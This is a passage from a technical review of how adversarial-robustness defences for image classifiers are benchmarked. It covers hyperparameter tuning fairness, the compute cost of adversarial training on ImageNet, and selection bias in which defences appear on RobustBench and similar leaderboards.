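| SABR | Bounds over a small region around an adversarial example | 20.46% | 20.96% | 21.14% |
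| MTL-IBP | A weighted mixture of the IBP loss and the loss under a PGD attack | 26.09% | 27.73% | 27.49% |

SABR's published score was 2.5 points higher than CROWN-IBP's, but after tuning it was 1.2 points lower. SABR's original advantage has gone, but the new order is uncertain because CROWN-IBP's lead shrinks to about half a point when averaged over three runs. The code, training schedules and verifiers also differed between the published and tuned results. MTL-IBP stayed well ahead throughout, so a large enough difference between methods can survive these changes.

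### Authors' settings reward whoever tuned most

A good argument for the as-published comparison is that authors usually know their method better than anyone else and want it to do well, so they are unlikely to weaken it by accident. A benchmark that chooses new settings loses that protection.

Some authors tune far more than others. Suppose the scores from different reasonable settings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n attempts then exceeds the mean by about c_n σ on average, where c_n is about 1.54 for 10 attempts and 2.51 for 100. If σ is one point, a team that tries 100 settings will score, on average, about one point higher than a team that tries 10, even if their methods are equally good. As the previous sections have shown, gaps between leading models are often smaller than that.

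Authors also have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. *AdaGAT* (2025), which proposes a variant of adversarial training, kept the rival methods at the settings from their original papers. Its two versions scored 53.59% and 53.87% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10, compared with 52.23% for its baseline, LBGAT. That gain is smaller than the effect of changing TRADES's weight decay. The TRADES models that Pang and colleagues had retrained five years earlier averaged 53.94% on the same architecture. The two studies may differ in other ways, so AdaGAT may still have an advantage, but a comparison that leaves the older methods at their original settings can't show this.

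### Common settings suit some methods better than others

Giving every method the same settings removes differences in how much their authors tuned them, but a setting can still help one method far more than another. When Pang and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 3.5 points for ordinary PGD training but by only 1.1 points for FastAT, which trains on one-step attacks, and 1.4 points for FreeAT, which reuses gradient computations to save time. Using the higher value for all three methods therefore favours PGD training.

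Pan and Yao (2026) took this approach in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplementing more than twenty methods, most of them designed to make adversarial training faster. They trained every method for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and weight decay. They also used label smoothing and weight averaging, in which the final model uses a running average of the weights from training. They argue that these give no method an advantage because every method receives them.

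Their results for PGD training show how much such choices matter. On CIFAR-10, it scores 50.49% under AutoAttack with weight averaging and 44.33% without. Fifteen of the 19 other methods score higher than the version without averaging, but none scores higher than the version with it. Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. Their own method, LIET, did reach 49.99% in a little over a third of the time. But a faster method beats PGD training with weight averaging only on TinyImageNet, where LIET leads by 0.11 points, which is within the variation between runs.

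The common settings may also have caused some methods to fail. NuAT, for example, scored 50.10% on CIFAR-10, second only to PGD training with weight averaging, but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where most methods scored above 20%. Pan and Yao treat this as a sign that NuAT is unstable. They may be right, but a poor match with the common settings or a mistake in the reimplementation could produce the same result. Running NuAT's original code with its original settings on CIFAR-100 would help to tell these explanations apart.

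Pan and Yao developed several of the methods in their benchmark, including LIET. They don't explain how they chose the shared settings, though nothing suggests that they did so to favour their own work. Shared settings will usually suit the methods that the researcher choosing them has worked with most.

### What counts as equal tuning?

Tuning every method separately avoids this problem, but researchers must then decide what to keep equal. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* fixed the amount of computation, allowing 140 minutes for each combination of network and training method. It regards an equal number of trials as just as valid, but its networks had between 5 and 90 million parameters, so equal trials would have taken far more computation for the large ones.

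The choice can affect the ranking. If one training run takes 10 minutes for a small network and 70 minutes for a large one, a budget of 140 minutes allows 14 attempts with the small network and two with the large one. Under the same assumptions as before, the best of 14 attempts is about 1.7σ above average and the best of two is about 0.6σ above. The budget rule alone therefore gives the small network an advantage of more than one standard deviation. That may be appropriate for choosing a network when computing power is limited, but it is misleading for judging which network can become more robust.

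Methods also differ in how many settings they have. The search ranges that Mao and colleagues list allow 24 combinations for IBP and 144 for TAPS, a newer method with an extra setting. Training once on TinyImageNet took about 19 hours for IBP and 78 hours for TAPS on a single graphics processor. Trying every combination would have taken about 19 days for IBP and more than 15 months for TAPS. Mao and colleagues used their own judgement to narrow the search to a feasible size, so the methods were not tuned strictly equally. They adjusted at least one setting by comparing results on training and validation images. Because they also report certified accuracy on the validation images, the tuned scores may be slightly too high.

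Ngnawé and colleagues used a tuning rule that needs less compute in their experiments with a gradually rising perturbation budget. They spent 30 minutes tuning the learning rate and weight decay for the standard method, which has a fixed budget, and then used the same values for their own method. This favours the standard method, so the large gains they found on some datasets are more convincing than if they had tuned each method separately. But if their method had lost, nobody could have told whether it was worse or just had unsuitable settings.

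They also chose the values by clean accuracy, which is much quicker to measure than robust accuracy. This is risky in adversarial training, where Pang and colleagues found that weight decay can change robust accuracy by several points while barely changing clean accuracy. Even choosing by robust accuracy can mislead if it is measured with the wrong attack. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks, while raising it improved robustness to query attacks.

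*SORA* (2026), another fast training method, reverses the usual imbalance in tuning. Its authors used one set of hyperparameters for their own method on every dataset and network, and spent at least as long tuning many of the rival methods as they had spent on their own. They argue that needing to be tuned is itself a drawback. Fast adversarial training is meant to save computation, so if a method works only after a long search, the user might as well run PGD training. This argument is sensible for methods meant to be fast, but weaker when the aim is to find the most robust model, however much computation it takes. The paper also warns that repeated tuning on a few datasets can gradually fit a method to those datasets' test images, even when researchers keep the validation images separate.

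### Using the authors' code in a matched comparison

Researchers can make a matched comparison by modifying the released code rather than rewriting it. Pang and colleagues trained their TRADES and PGD models this way. The code already contained the loss, the training attack and many small details that a paper might leave out. A researcher who starts from it can change one setting at a time and attribute any change in the score to that setting.

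The researcher can also run the reproduction check with the original settings before tuning. For IBP on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10%, and Mao and colleagues' code gave 93.18% with the same hyperparameters. Tuning raised it to 93.80%. Because the first two figures are so close, most of the improvement probably came from the new settings.

The TRADES result is harder to interpret because the model retrained with the original weight decay scored 1.2 points below the released checkpoint. The higher weight decay gave an average score of 54.28%, which is 2.4 points above that retrained model but only 1.2 above the checkpoint. The higher weight decay clearly helped, but the size of the improvement depends on which of the two is the right baseline.

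The authors' settings are also useful during the search. If the experimenter includes them among the values to try, the tuned model should do at least as well as the original on the validation images, apart from chance, so a clear drop suggests that something is wrong. Most methods improved in the *CTBENCH* experiments, but CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from a published 33.38% to 32.59%. The published figure was the best of three runs, which would normally make it slightly high. But the new runs had a standard deviation of only 0.18 points, so that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. CROWN-IBP's accuracy on unaltered images rose by about two points, so the new recipe may have traded some robustness for it. Running the original code again with its original settings would show whether the drop came from the new recipe or from the rewritten code.

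## Why do so few defences come with ImageNet code?

Researchers benchmarking a defence on ImageNet often have no original code to run, mainly because training a robust ImageNet model can take hundreds of times as much computation as training a robust CIFAR-10 model. Settings tuned on CIFAR-10 also don't carry over reliably, so anyone who extends a defence to ImageNet may need many training runs to get a fair result.

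### How the cost adds up

The computation in adversarial training grows roughly in proportion to four quantities:

$$C\propto E\times N\times P\times (K+1)$$

E is the number of epochs, N the number of training images, P the number of pixels in each image and K the number of attack steps. Each update needs K gradients for the attack and one for the weights, and each gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) give this rule in *Adversarial Training for Free!*

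If the network, the attack and the number of epochs stay the same, moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet multiplies the cost by

$$\frac{1{,}280{,}000}{50{,}000}\times\frac{224\times 224}{32\times 32}=25.6\times 49\approx 1{,}250$$

A ten-step attack multiplies it by another 11. One robust ImageNet model would then take as much computation as nearly 14,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 models.

Reported training times suggest that both factors are too high. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for 15 epochs each, using the same one-step attack and the same type of graphics card. CIFAR-10 took 6.3 minutes on one card and ImageNet took 12.1 hours on four, about 460 times as much card time. The ImageNet run used a larger network but started with reduced images. ImageNet networks also tend to shrink the image in their first layers, so they need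 less computation per pixel. ConvNeXt, for example, starts by merging each block of 4 by 4 pixels.

The attack factor is more accurate for short attacks. Seven-step training on CIFAR-10 took Shafahi and colleagues 6.9 times as long as ordinary training, compared with a predicted 8. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) gives a factor of 9 for ten steps. But *Ignition Phase* (2025) measured only 6.4 for 20 steps. An attack step can be quicker than a training step because it doesn't need gradients for the weights, and fixed overhead such as data loading may also have slowed the ordinary epochs.

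### The first robust ImageNet models

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio made the first serious attempt at adversarial training on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), using 50 machines to train on one-step attacks. With perturbations of up to 4/255, their network classified 74.0% of images correctly under a one-step attack but only 7.5% under a repeated version of it. They also tried training on multi-step attacks, which took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) scaled PGD training to ImageNet with 53 machines, three of them in reserve.

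In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) used 128 V100 graphics processors to train on 30-step attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. Each processor handled 32 images at a time, for a total batch of 4,096. Training for 110 epochs took 38 hours for ResNet-101 and 52 hours for ResNet-152. A single V100 would have needed about nine months to train ResNet-152.

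"Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness" proposes adding layers that remove noise from a network's internal values. These layers raised ResNet-152's accuracy under a ten-step attack from 52.5% to 55.7%. Reproducing that 3.2-point gain requires training two networks of this size, one with the layers and one without.

Xie and colleagues also used targeted attacks, choosing the wrong class at random. According to *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022), the most common ImageNet set-up is now an untargeted attack at 4/255, which is harder to defend against than the targeted one in a follow-up by Xie and Yuille. A benchmark that uses the common set-up would therefore need to change this method's training attack to compare it fairly with others.

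Shafahi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that "only a few research teams" had had the resources to train robust ImageNet models. They added that several defences that add a penalty to the training loss had not been applied to problems of this size, and that certified defences had mostly been demonstrated on small networks and low-resolution images.

### Free and fast adversarial training

In PGD training, the passes that strengthen the attack do nothing to improve the weights. Shafahi and colleagues proposed a method, "free" adversarial training, in which every pass does both:

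1. Take a batch of images and add the perturbation left over from the previous batch.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, computing gradients for the weights and the pixels together.
3. Update the weights, move each pixel value by the full budget in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip the perturbation to the budget.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the batch has had m passes, then take the next batch.

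Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training. With m set to 4 and a perturbation budget of 2/255, a ResNet-50 reached 43.4% robust accuracy on ImageNet after about two days of training on four P100 GPUs.

At 4/255, free training reached 31.8% robust accuracy in 50 hours, while two-step PGD training reached 36.3% in 174 hours. Shafahi and colleagues call the PGD result only slightly better, but 4.5 points is more than many new defences gain over older ones. Free training almost closed the gap with a larger network, ResNet-152, but took 2.4 times as long as it did with the ResNet-50.

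Wong and colleagues reduced the computation further by returning to one-step attacks. Their "fast" method starts from a random perturbation, takes one step of 1.25 times the budget and clips the result. It needs two pairs of passes per batch, but far fewer epochs. They also used lower numerical precision, a learning rate that rises and then falls, and small images early in training. The table compares the two methods on ImageNet, using a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts to measure robust accuracy.

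| Budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours on four RTX 2080 Ti cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Free, m = 4 | 64.4% | 43.3% | 52.2 |
| 2/255 | Fast | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12.1 |
| 4/255 | Free, m = 4 | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52.2 |
| 4/255 | Fast | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12.1 |

Part of the time difference comes from the lower precision, which would have cut free training to 38.8 hours. The fast method also lost 3.5 to 5 points of clean accuracy.

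Fast training can fail completely if one setting is wrong. On CIFAR-10, a step of 10/255 gave 46.1% robust accuracy and a step of 16/255 gave 0%. In this failure, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to resist the one-step attack but loses all robustness to stronger ones. Many later papers propose ways to prevent it, but *SORA* points out that several of them need tuning for each dataset and network.

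### What training costs now

The computing needed for adversarial training has fallen most for researchers who can start from an existing model. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) adversarially trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on ImageNet. Training the smaller version took about ten hours on one A100 processor, and training the larger one took about six days on four. Generating the image captions the method needs took another ten days on two A100s.

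*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adapted a large vision-language model on four H100s using 216,000 images (9,000 batches of 24), about a sixth of one ImageNet epoch. The paper kept an earlier method's defaults for all but a few settings, which was possible only because that method's authors had specified them.

At the other extreme, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a giant vision transformer on images from the web in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, and beat the previous ImageNet record under the ℓ∞ bound by 11.4 points. To save computation, they showed the network 5.12 billion images at only 84 by 84 pixels, then trained it briefly at higher resolution. The first phase alone covered as many pixels as about 560 ImageNet epochs. They published their code and weights, so other groups can easily test the model, which reaches 71.0% robust accuracy. Few groups would have the computing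 power to retrain it, and Wang and colleagues themselves relied on computing time from several support programmes.

The table compares these compute requirements. An A100 does much more work per processor-hour than a P100, so the last column gives only a rough comparison.

| Source | Model and training | Hardware | Time | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-152, 30-step PGD | 128 V100 | 52 hours | 6,656 |
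| Shafahi and colleagues | ResNet-50, two-step PGD | 4 P100 | 174 hours | 696 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | ResNet-50, free | 4 P100 | 50 hours | 201 |
| Wong and colleagues | ResNet-50, fast | 4 RTX 2080 Ti | 12 hours | 49 |
| *Quality Text, Robust Vision* | Larger CLIP model, from existing weights | 4 A100 | 6 days | 576 |
| *Quality Text, Robust Vision* | Smaller CLIP model, from existing weights | 1 A100 | 10 hours | 10 |

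Many researchers still lack the computing power to train on ImageNet. In 2020, *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* used a smaller substitute because only one graphics card was available. According to *Generalist++* (2025), computing demands still limit large-scale adversarial training. *SORA* (2026) omits ImageNet experiments for lack of computing power, although its method is designed to reduce the computation needed for training. *Ignition Phase* replaces the first 10 to 30 of 100 adversarial epochs with ordinary ones, but this shortens training by only 8% to 25%, which is too little to make ImageNet much more accessible.

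### What a CIFAR-10 repository lacks

Authors who publish only CIFAR-10 code leave a good deal for others to write. Changing the name of the dataset is rarely enough.

| Part of the code | Usual form for CIFAR-10 | What ImageNet needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data loading | All training images fit in memory, at 154 MB | Continuous reading and decoding of 1.28 million files |
| Hardware | One graphics processor | Several processors that combine their gradients after each batch |
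| Preprocessing | Images already 32 by 32 pixels | Resizing and cropping, with the attack applied afterwards |
| Network | Ten outputs, and early layers that keep fine detail | 1,000 outputs, and early layers that shrink the image |
| Schedule | Often 100 to 200 epochs, with 7 or 10 attack steps | Often 50 to 300 epochs, with one to three attack steps |
| Tuned settings | In the released code | Usually missing |

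Some of the work of writing ImageNet code is routine, because public code for ordinary ImageNet training already handles data loading and multiple processors. The defence itself can be harder to adapt. Some fast methods reuse perturbations from earlier in training. At one byte per pixel value, storing one perturbation for each training image takes 154 MB on CIFAR-10 and about 193 GB on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, so the programmer may have to redesign that part of the method.

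Splitting a batch across processors can also bring back the batch-normalisation fault described in the previous section, unless the code synchronises the statistics. Xie and colleagues split each batch of 4,096 images across processors, with 32 images on each.

Choosing the final checkpoint needs new code too. Singh and colleagues set aside 4,000 ImageNet images and tested checkpoints on them with a one-step attack. That worked for small networks, but the larger networks' checkpoints had scores too close to choose between, so the team switched to a ten-step attack.

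### Why CIFAR-10 settings don't carry over

Pang and colleagues warn that their findings on CIFAR-10 may not apply to other datasets. One reason is that the usual budget falls from 8/255 to 4/255 on ImageNet, which changes how hard the training problem is and how large the attack's steps should be. The attack also usually takes fewer steps, to save computation. Two steps of 2/255 can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of a 4/255 budget, but only halfway to the edge of an 8/255 budget.

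The best setting for a defence can change with the dataset and perturbation budget. In Free training, the best m was 8 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but 4 on ImageNet at 2/255. Using 8 on ImageNet would have lowered robust accuracy from 43.4% to 40.0%.

Batch sizes differ even more. Most CIFAR-10 recipes use batches of 128 or 256 images, while Xie and colleagues used 4,096. Pang and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size on CIFAR-10. Doing the same here would turn a rate of 0.1 for batches of 128 into 3.2 for batches of 4,096, more than ten times the highest rate in the recipes they surveyed. The batch size itself has a modest effect. According to *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), reducing it from 4,096 to 1,024 or 2,048 improved robust accuracy on ImageNet by about a point, while batches of 512 and 8,192 did slightly worse than 4,096.

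The optimiser often changes along with the network. Pang and colleagues recommend a weight decay of 0.0005 with SGD, and Singh and colleagues use 0.05 with AdamW. Both optimisers multiply weight decay by the learning rate, which starts at 0.1 in the first recipe and peaks at 0.001 in the second, so the second recipe's decay isn't a hundred times stronger in practice. Copying a weight decay value without its optimiser and learning rate would give a very different amount of decay.

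Wong and colleagues said ImageNet was too large for a comprehensive search, so they tested free training with the schedule and image sizes of their own fast method. At 4/255, free training's robust accuracy fell from 31.1% to 22.2%. Doubling the epochs, which matched the fast method's computing time, raised it only to 27.1%. They say this doesn't prove the two sets of techniques incompatible, since proper tuning might recover the loss. But a benchmark that used these settings for both methods would have put fast training 3 to 8 points ahead, even though free training was slightly better with its own settings.

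Other authors have reused their CIFAR-10 settings on ImageNet. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) did so because ImageNet training took so much computation, and says that tuning could improve the results. Its method scored 40.4% against a one-step black-box attack, while PGD training scored 47.4%. Nobody can tell how much of that gap comes from the settings. *Generalist++* reduced the attack from ten steps to three, set a new weight decay and doubled the number of epochs, but kept its other CIFAR settings. On ResNet-50, one version of its method beat standard adversarial training by 0.92 points under AutoAttack, a margin that different settings could easily reverse.

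Short schedules cause a similar problem. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) trained for ten epochs on ImageNet to save time. Its method raised the AutoAttack score of ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, from 28.8% to 34.6%. Singh and colleagues later reached 50.0% by training the same type of network for 50 epochs with a better recipe. The ten-epoch result shows that the method helps an undertrained network, but the gain might shrink or disappear in a well-trained one.

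### Which choices matter on ImageNet

Singh and colleagues show most clearly what an ImageNet recipe needs. The changes that improved ConvNeXt-T, described earlier, helped ViT-S by very different amounts. The first three rows below build on one another, and the fourth compares the finished recipe with and without a different input block.

| Change | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a network trained on clean images | +4.5 points | +7.3 points |
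| Add heavy data augmentation | +4.9 | +0.1 |
| Train for 300 epochs instead of 50 | +2.1 | +4.8 |
| Replace the input layer with a small convolutional block | +0.9 | +4.1 |

The first change takes little compute, because anyone can download weights from ordinary ImageNet training. The third multiplies the compute needed for adversarial training by six. It also goes against findings on CIFAR-10, where long training often reduces robust accuracy. Heavy augmentation probably explains much of the difference, since it makes the training images harder to memorise.

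Other choices made less difference. Using two attack steps instead of one added 1.1 points to ConvNeXt-T with the convolutional block, and a third step added 0.7 in the 300-epoch version. Replacing ordinary PGD with AutoAttack's self-adjusting version during training added 1.1 points to the plain ConvNeXt-T. Setting label smoothing to 0 or 0.2 instead of 0.1 changed scores by at most 0.2 points, and pretraining on a much larger version of ImageNet changed them by at most 0.4 in either direction. Limited computing power is therefore better used on the choices in the table and on weight decay, where a bad value lowered ConvNeXt-T's score by 20 points.

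A good recipe can also save computation. Singh and colleagues measure this by counting the pairs of forward and backward passes per training image. An earlier ConvNeXt-T reached 44.4% with 220 pairs. Their ConvNeXt-T reached 46.5% with 150, and their version with the convolutional block reached 46.4% with 100. Increasing the number of pairs from 150 to 1,200 raised that version from 47.5% to 50.2%, so the last 2.7 points took eight times the computation.

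Finding this recipe took around 20,000 A100 hours, or about 15 weeks of running eight A100s continuously. Even then, the team had to leave out several architectures.

### What it would cost to tune one defence

Suppose that a benchmark's authors want to tune one defence on ImageNet and try three learning rates with three values of weight decay, nine runs in all. *Revisiting Residual Connections* (2025) reports that ordinary ImageNet training of ViT-S takes about 15 hours on eight L40S processors, or 120 processor-hours. The K+1 rule then gives these estimates:

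| Training attack | One run | Nine runs | Time for nine runs on eight processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 240 processor-hours | 2,160 | 11 days |
| Two steps | 360 | 3,240 | 17 days |
| Ten steps | 1,320 | 11,880 | 62 days |

The rule overstates the compute that long attacks need, so the last row is probably too high. But the table leaves out failed runs, repeats with other random seeds and the final AutoAttack tests. Ordinary training of ViT-B takes 42 hours on the same hardware, so the two-step search with that model would take 47 days instead of 17.

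The same search is easy on CIFAR-10. Wong and colleagues trained a small network with seven-step PGD in 69 minutes on one graphics card, so nine runs would finish overnight.

A benchmark also has to tune more than one defence. Tuning ten defences with two-step attacks would occupy the eight processors for about five and a half months, and someone would first have to write the missing ImageNet code for each. If one defence did badly, it would still be unclear whether the method scales poorly, the new code has a bug or the right settings lie outside the search grid.

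## Which defences remain in an ImageNet comparison, and how does that bias it?

A benchmark that accepts only the authors' own models loses most defences when it moves from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, because few groups have trained ImageNet versions. RobustBench gives an idea of the loss. In 2021, Croce and colleagues counted 63 models on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the ℓ∞ bound, 14 for CIFAR-100 and 6 for ImageNet. All three lists have grown since:

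| Dataset | Leaderboard, 2021 | Model Zoo, 2021 | Leaderboard, 2026 | Model Zoo, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63 | 39 | 98 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14 | 14 | 38 | 38 |
| ImageNet | 6 | 5 | 30 | 29 |

The 2026 leaderboard figures for the two CIFAR datasets come from RobustBench's pages in April, and the ImageNet figure comes from Bunzel. The CIFAR-10 counts and the ImageNet Model Zoo count for 2026 each leave out one undefended network.

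In 2021 there were more than ten CIFAR-10 models for every ImageNet one, and now there are about three. But ImageNet papers often contribute several sizes of network, so counting papers is more informative. The 98 CIFAR-10 models come from 68 papers, and the 29 downloadable ImageNet models come from 13. Only seven papers are on both lists, so 61 of the CIFAR-10 papers have no ImageNet model in the Model Zoo. Under the ℓ2 bound, it has 20 defended CIFAR-10 models and none for ImageNet.

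Recent defences are missing from both datasets. RobustBench's code had last changed on 31 March 2025, according to an August 2025 record on Ecosyste.ms, and no paper on the ImageNet list is dated after 2024.

Studies that take their models from RobustBench have the same imbalance. For example, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) took 71 defended models for CIFAR-10 from it but only 21 for ImageNet.

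### Who supplied the ImageNet models

Four papers supplied 16 of the 29 ImageNet models. Six came from Singh and colleagues, four from a 2023 benchmarking study by Liu and colleagues, and three from the XCiT paper. The other three came from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), which examines whether robust networks make better starting points for other tasks. The table sorts all 13 papers by what they contribute.

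| Contribution | Papers | Models | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training recipes or pretraining for modern networks | 4 | 13 | 59.68% |
| A benchmarking study | 1 | 4 | 59.56% |
| Additions to, or mixtures of, trained models | 2 | 3 | 58.92% |
| A penalty on input gradients | 1 | 2 | 53.82% |
| Design rules for convolutional networks | 1 | 1 | 48.94% |
| Faster training or selection of training data | 2 | 2 | 40.60% |
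| Robust networks for general use | 2 | 4 | 38.14% |

The top model comes from *MIMIR* (2023), which pretrains a vision transformer on adversarial examples by having it reconstruct partly hidden images. A penalty limits how much information about the adversarial example reaches the network's internal representation.

The gradient penalty is the clearest departure from adversarial training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodriguez-Munoz et al., 2024) trains only on unaltered images and penalises the network when small pixel changes would sharply alter its loss. It reports 52% robust accuracy, against 56% for the best three-step PGD training, while using 60% as much computation.

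The ImageNet list does not include TRADES, MART or any certified defence. Much of the research on CIFAR-10 concerns new training losses such as TRADES and MART. The ImageNet papers are mostly about how to train a large modern network well, which Singh and colleagues say was unexplored when they began.

Nine of the 29 models, those of Singh and colleagues and the three XCiT networks, come from papers co-written by a RobustBench maintainer. On CIFAR-10, at least eight of 98 models do. The maintainers run the same attack on every model and are more likely than other researchers to know how to submit one, so this needn't mean favouritism.

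### Two benchmarks with no ImageNet defence in common

Dong and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 and ImageNet eight models each, so the numbers alone hide the loss. Their ImageNet list is:

| Defence | How it works | Network | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training, for comparison | Inception v3 | 78.0% |
| Ens-AT | Trains on adversarial examples from other models as well | Inception v3 | 73.5% |
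| ALP | Adversarial training that also matches the outputs for clean and altered images | ResNet-50 | 49.0% |
| FD | PGD training with the noise-removing layers of Xie and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 64.3% |
| JPEG | Compresses the image | Inception v3 | 77.3% |
| Bit-Red | Reduces the number of colour levels | Inception v3 | 61.8% |
| R&P | Resizes and pads the image at random | Inception v3 | 77.0% |
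| RandMix | Randomises the input and gives a certificate | Inception v3 | 52.4% |

JPEG compression is the only defence on both the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 lists. TRADES, both ensemble defences, and the PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues are only on the CIFAR-10 list.

The mix of methods also changes, since four of the seven ImageNet defences alter the input, compared with one of the seven on CIFAR-10. A defence such as JPEG compression can use an ordinary pretrained classifier, so extending it to ImageNet takes almost no computation. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that many defences of this type were already broken. Requiring public ImageNet models therefore favoured defences that were easy to scale up, whether or not they worked.

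Losing TRADES on ImageNet also affected what the benchmark could show about transfer attacks. On CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues used TRADES as the substitute model for building adversarial examples, except when they attacked TRADES itself. On ImageNet they used a ResNet-152. MIM and DIM, two attacks designed to transfer well, did better than a basic attack on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet images are larger. That may be right, but the substitute and nearly all the defences had changed as well. With an ImageNet version of TRADES, they could have trained the substitute by the same method on both datasets.

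None of the seven ImageNet defences is in RobustBench's Model Zoo. Its entry rules exclude R&P and RandMix because they are random, and Bit-Red because rounding leaves no useful gradient. The three adversarially trained models were built for a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times RobustBench's. In 2021 the Model Zoo also accepted only PyTorch models, which ruled out older code in other frameworks. Both benchmarks rely on the authors' models, and on CIFAR-10 they share PGD training and TRADES.

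### How many defences have code that runs?

*AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025) gives figures for defences in general. It started from nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and a language model reduced those to 1,652 candidate defence papers. Dropping papers without a link to public code and checking the rest by hand left the 211 mentioned earlier. *AutoAdvExBench* got 46 of these (22%) to run.

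The 1,652 papers include many non-defence papers that the language model let through, and the 211 include only defences that differ from each other. Dozens of variants of adversarial training, for example, differ in ways that matter for training but not to an attacker, so only one or a few were kept. The ratio of 211 to 1,652 therefore understates the share of defence papers that have code.

The 22% figure also needs care, because a failure to run doesn't show that a paper is wrong, and some of the code might have run with more time. The diversity filter removed many of the adversarial-training variants most worth ranking in an ImageNet benchmark, and their success rate could be quite different. Other researchers wrote some of the working code. The figures cover defences on any image dataset, so they don't show how many would run on ImageNet.

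### Why the survivors are not a random sample

Even if defences were lost at random, the ImageNet comparison would probably miss the best one. If the seven papers on both RobustBench lists were a random draw from the 68 on CIFAR-10, they would include the best method only about 10% of the time. If the methods' true quality were normally distributed, the best of seven would on average be about one standard deviation worse than the best of 68.

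The actual selection is not random. Let S_i be the score that defence i would reach on ImageNet if someone trained it well, and let a_i be 1 if it has an ImageNet model and 0 if it doesn't. The average among available defences then differs from the average of all defences by

$$\bar S_{\text{available}}-\bar S_{\text{all}}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,S)}{\bar a}$$

where ā is the share of defences that have a model. The difference is zero only if availability is unrelated to quality. It is positive if better defences are more likely to have models, and a small ā makes it larger for the same covariance.

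RobustBench's ImageNet list is probably biased towards successful defences. Five models on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard, all proposed as defences in papers, have a robust accuracy below 10%. The lowest score among the ImageNet defences is 25.32%, for a small ResNet-18, so a reader who looked only at ImageNet would not learn that published defences sometimes fail completely. Authors who doubt their method, or who get a poor result in a first ImageNet trial, have little reason to spend weeks of computing time on a full model and release it.

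In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, the bias may go in the opposite direction, because input transformations needed little enough compute to include, even though many did not work. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how each benchmark finds its models, and correcting it would require knowing how the missing defences perform.

A defence's date also matters. The five oldest models on RobustBench's ImageNet list, from 2019 and 2020, are now among the bottom six. The list has no papers from 2021, while the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has 11, so that year's ideas are missing from the ImageNet comparison. Some of the 2021 papers used large numbers of artificial images for training, an approach that later became standard among the CIFAR-10 leaders.

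A model can also be missing from the Model Zoo even if its developers had the computing power to train it and released it. Wang and colleagues' giant vision transformer has public weights and scores 11 points higher than MIMIR, but it is not listed there. A benchmark that takes all its models from the Model Zoo would miss the most robust ImageNet model described so far.

### Separating the method from everything else

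The remaining defences also differ in network architecture as well as method. On CIFAR-10, the 20 most robust models all use wide residual networks, alone or in combination, and the best transformer ranks 44th. On ImageNet, the top 16 all use Swin transformers, ConvNeXts or ViTs, and the first residual network ranks 17th. Comparing a 2020 defence on a ResNet-50 with a 2023 defence on a Swin-L therefore also compares the two networks.

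The choice of network can change the result a lot. The six models from Singh and colleagues range from 48.08% for a small ViT to 57.70% for a large ConvNeXt. Those from Salman and colleagues range from 25.32% for a ResNet-18 to 38.14% for a wide ResNet-50.

Comparing methods on the same network removes this problem, but few ImageNet models allow it. Swin-B has the most entries, with four:

| Method on Swin-B | Robust accuracy |
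|---|---|
| The benchmarking study by Liu and colleagues | 56.16% |
| *MIMIR* | 55.90% |
| Gradient penalty | 51.56% |
| The recipe from *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* | 38.30% |

The last model is 18 points behind the first, but it was trained for only ten epochs, so it would be unfair to attribute the gap to its method.

The top two defences swap places depending on the size of the network. On Swin-L, *MIMIR* leads Liu's model by 59.68% to 59.56%, a difference of six images out of 5,000. On Swin-B, it trails by 13 images. Neither difference is large enough to show which training method is better.

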